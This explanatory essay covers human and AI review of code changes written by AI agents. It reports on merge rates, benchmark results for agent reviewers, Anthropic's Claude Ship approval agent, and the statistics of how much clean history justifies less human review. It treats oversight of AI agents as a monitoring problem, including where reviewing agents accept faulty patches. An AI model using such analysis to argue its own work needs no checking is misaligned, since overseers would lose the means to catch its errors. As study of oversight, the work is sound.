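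Even a leading laboratory like Google DeepMind still needs a lot of human work. The share of code changes that people there delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September, according to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The other 88% or so needed a person to steer or contribute, and a person checked every change before release, including the fully delegated ones.

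### Where to spend the reading

When a team can't review everything carefully, it can concentrate on the changes that could do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 changes include 100 risky ones, of which 20% are wrong at a cost of $5,000 each, and 900 routine ones, of which 5% are wrong at a cost of $100 each. The team has time to review 100 changes carefully, and careful review catches 60% of errors. Reviewing the 100 risky changes prevents $60,000 of harm, compared with about $6,300 for 100 changes chosen at random.

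Focusing review on risky changes works only if the team can tell which changes are risky, and a one-line change to a settings file may look routine and still take down a service. Reviewing a random sample of the changes judged routine prevents little harm directly, but it can show that the team is misjudging risk. The two policies therefore work best together, with most review time going to risky changes and a little to the sample.

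Tracking how often each kind of change gets merged can help people decide which work to give agents. A maintainer writing for CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, found that 62% of agents' accessibility changes were good enough to merge. In another category the rate was 8%, with 11 changes merged and 129 not, so the maintainer's system stopped giving agents that work. These rates reflect one person's decisions and don't count faults found later.

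Reviewers can also save time by checking the specification and the outcome instead of the code. Krentsel and colleagues observe that people can often judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind it. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent pays one. In the login example, a reviewer could spend half an hour on the patch and never think of hardware keys, but would need only a few seconds to read a report that 41 staff would be unable to sign in.

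Reviewing outcomes misses faults that appear only under conditions the trial run never produces, such as two people editing the same record at once. Someone still has to read the code where such faults would be serious, and a written specification helps with that too. In a very small test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs without a specification. But when the bugs depended on unstated knowledge of the business, detection by AI reviewers ranged from 0% to 100%.

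### Letting agents review

Agents can read every change, however long the queue. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 named the bug in one of its five most important comments on 71.9% of changes, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. Each review cost $2.97 on average. The agent did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on code from two large company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in those lines.

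The agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the human and agent reviews would catch 82.1% of all the bugs. The human reviewers had caught 50% of all the bugs but only about 36% of those the agent missed, so a team that adds a person after an agent should expect that person to catch a smaller share of the remaining bugs. Even that lower rate assumes that people would read as carefully after seeing the agent's review, which Tufano's experiment gives reason to doubt.

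Shen and colleagues measured how often an agent approves a bad change and how often it rejects a good one, which CRBugBench doesn't show. They gave 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework, to Claude 5.5 models. All the patches had passed the project's tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong.

| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted, out of 55 | Right patches rejected, out of 35 | Average cost |
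|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, review by Opus at medium effort raises the share of right patches among those accepted from 83% to 91%. Repeating the review may add little, since Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 patches that it reviewed again at high effort. (Different models can share blind spots too, as the results on model judges showed.)

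The 45% may make the reviewers look worse than they are. A model that examined the labels flagged 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong as cases where the original issue might not require what the stricter test checked, so some of them may be acceptable. No people reviewed the same patches, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

Anthropic's Claude Ship, launched in November 2026, lets an agent give the final approval. One agent reviews the change, another fixes failed tests and answers comments, and a third approves the change or asks for a person, under a policy the team writes. With the right policy and automatic merging, a change can reach the shared code without a person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Spargo (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let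 AI agents approve code* that Anthropic sorts its own changes by risk. Changes to written instructions may need no human approval, ordinary product changes may need one reviewer, and the riskiest may need two.

Anthropic's evidence for the approach comes from its Claude Code team, where the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September while the share reverted fell by more than 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). If the figures were exactly double and 40%, the number of reverted changes would have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Reverts also leave out faults that nobody noticed. Claude's review was one part of the team's larger process, so the figures don't isolate its effect.

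Earlier figures for the reviewing agent have a similar gap because they don't show how many bugs it missed. The share of Anthropic's changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the agent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, daily.dev reports. That suggests few false alarms, but the number of missed bugs is the most important figure for an agent that can approve changes. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

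### How much clean history is enough?

A team may want to stop reviewing some kind of change after a long run without errors. If the true error rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 30 changes without an error, the true error rate could still be about 10%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 changes without an error, or about 4,700 with one error.

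To judge whether it can do without human review, a team needs a record of the agent's work before people corrected it. If reviewers caught 50 mistakes among 3,000 changes, the lack of faults in the finished product doesn't show that the team can stop reviewing. Claude Ship's observe-only mode, which Anthropic recommends to most customers at first, can supply this record. The agent reports what it would have approved while people still decide, and the team counts the approvals that people would have refused.

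The people making that comparison also miss errors. If they catch 60% of errors and find none in n cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/(0.6n) instead of 3/n. The team then needs 5,000 cases instead of 3,000 to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

Similar cases provide less evidence than independent ones. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, found no errors in 178 claims made by an AI review system. If the claims were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 1.7%. Kwon quotes 2.1%, which matches the top of a two-sided 95% interval, but declines to use it as an upper limit because the claims came from only eight cases and weren't independent. If errors within a case always occurred together, there would be only eight independent trials, and the one-sided bound would be 31%.

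A record of 3,000 changes may likewise include 2,500 almost identical updates to third-party software packages, which are little evidence of how reliably the agent changes the payment system. Jarmak therefore recommends extending an agent's authority to one class of action at a time, using only evidence from that class.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little a clean record promises about the future. Someone who begins with no view of the error rate, treating every value as equally likely, and then sees n clean cases should expect the next n to be clean with a probability of

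(n + 1) / (2n + 1),

or about one half. After 3,000 clean changes, there is still about an even chance of at least one error in the next 3,000.

Testing alone can't supply enough evidence about very rare disasters. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that is allowed to fail about once in a billion hours. Testing one copy for that long would take more than 100,000 years. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because experiments such as Knight and Leveson's had found that such programs fail together.

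As with the tests and the model judge, the rates at which successive layers of review accept wrong work can be multiplied only if each rate was measured on errors that the earlier layers had let through. Under that condition, tests that accept 10% of wrong work, a reviewing agent that accepts 47% and a person who accepts 40% would together let through about 2%.

All these calculations hold only if the system stays the same. A new model may make fewer mistakes overall but fail on tasks the old one handled well. On CRBugBench, some newer models caught more bugs in total but missed some that an earlier model had caught, with regressions of up to 8.9%. Changes to the prompt, the tools or the kind of work can have the same effect. The old record is still a reason to expect good results, but the 3/n bound calculated from it doesn't apply to the new system.

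At Stripe's rate of 1,300 agent-written changes a week, 3,000 changes take a little over two weeks, although slow faults may take much longer to appear. At OpenAI's rate of about 14 per working day, they take about ten months. Anthropic's strongest public model changed more than once in a period that long, so a team that always upgrades may never finish collecting evidence on one model. Running the new model on saved tasks with known answers can replace some of the evidence lost in an upgrade, if the tasks still resemble the current work.

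A team that stops reviewing every change in a class can still review a random sample to check whether the agent is getting worse. Suppose it reviews 65 of 1,300 changes a week, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the changes they see. If a new model raises the error rate from 0.1% to 5%, reviewers have an 86% chance of catching at least one error in the first week. If the rate only doubles to 0.2%, the chance is about 8%, and the team may not notice for months.
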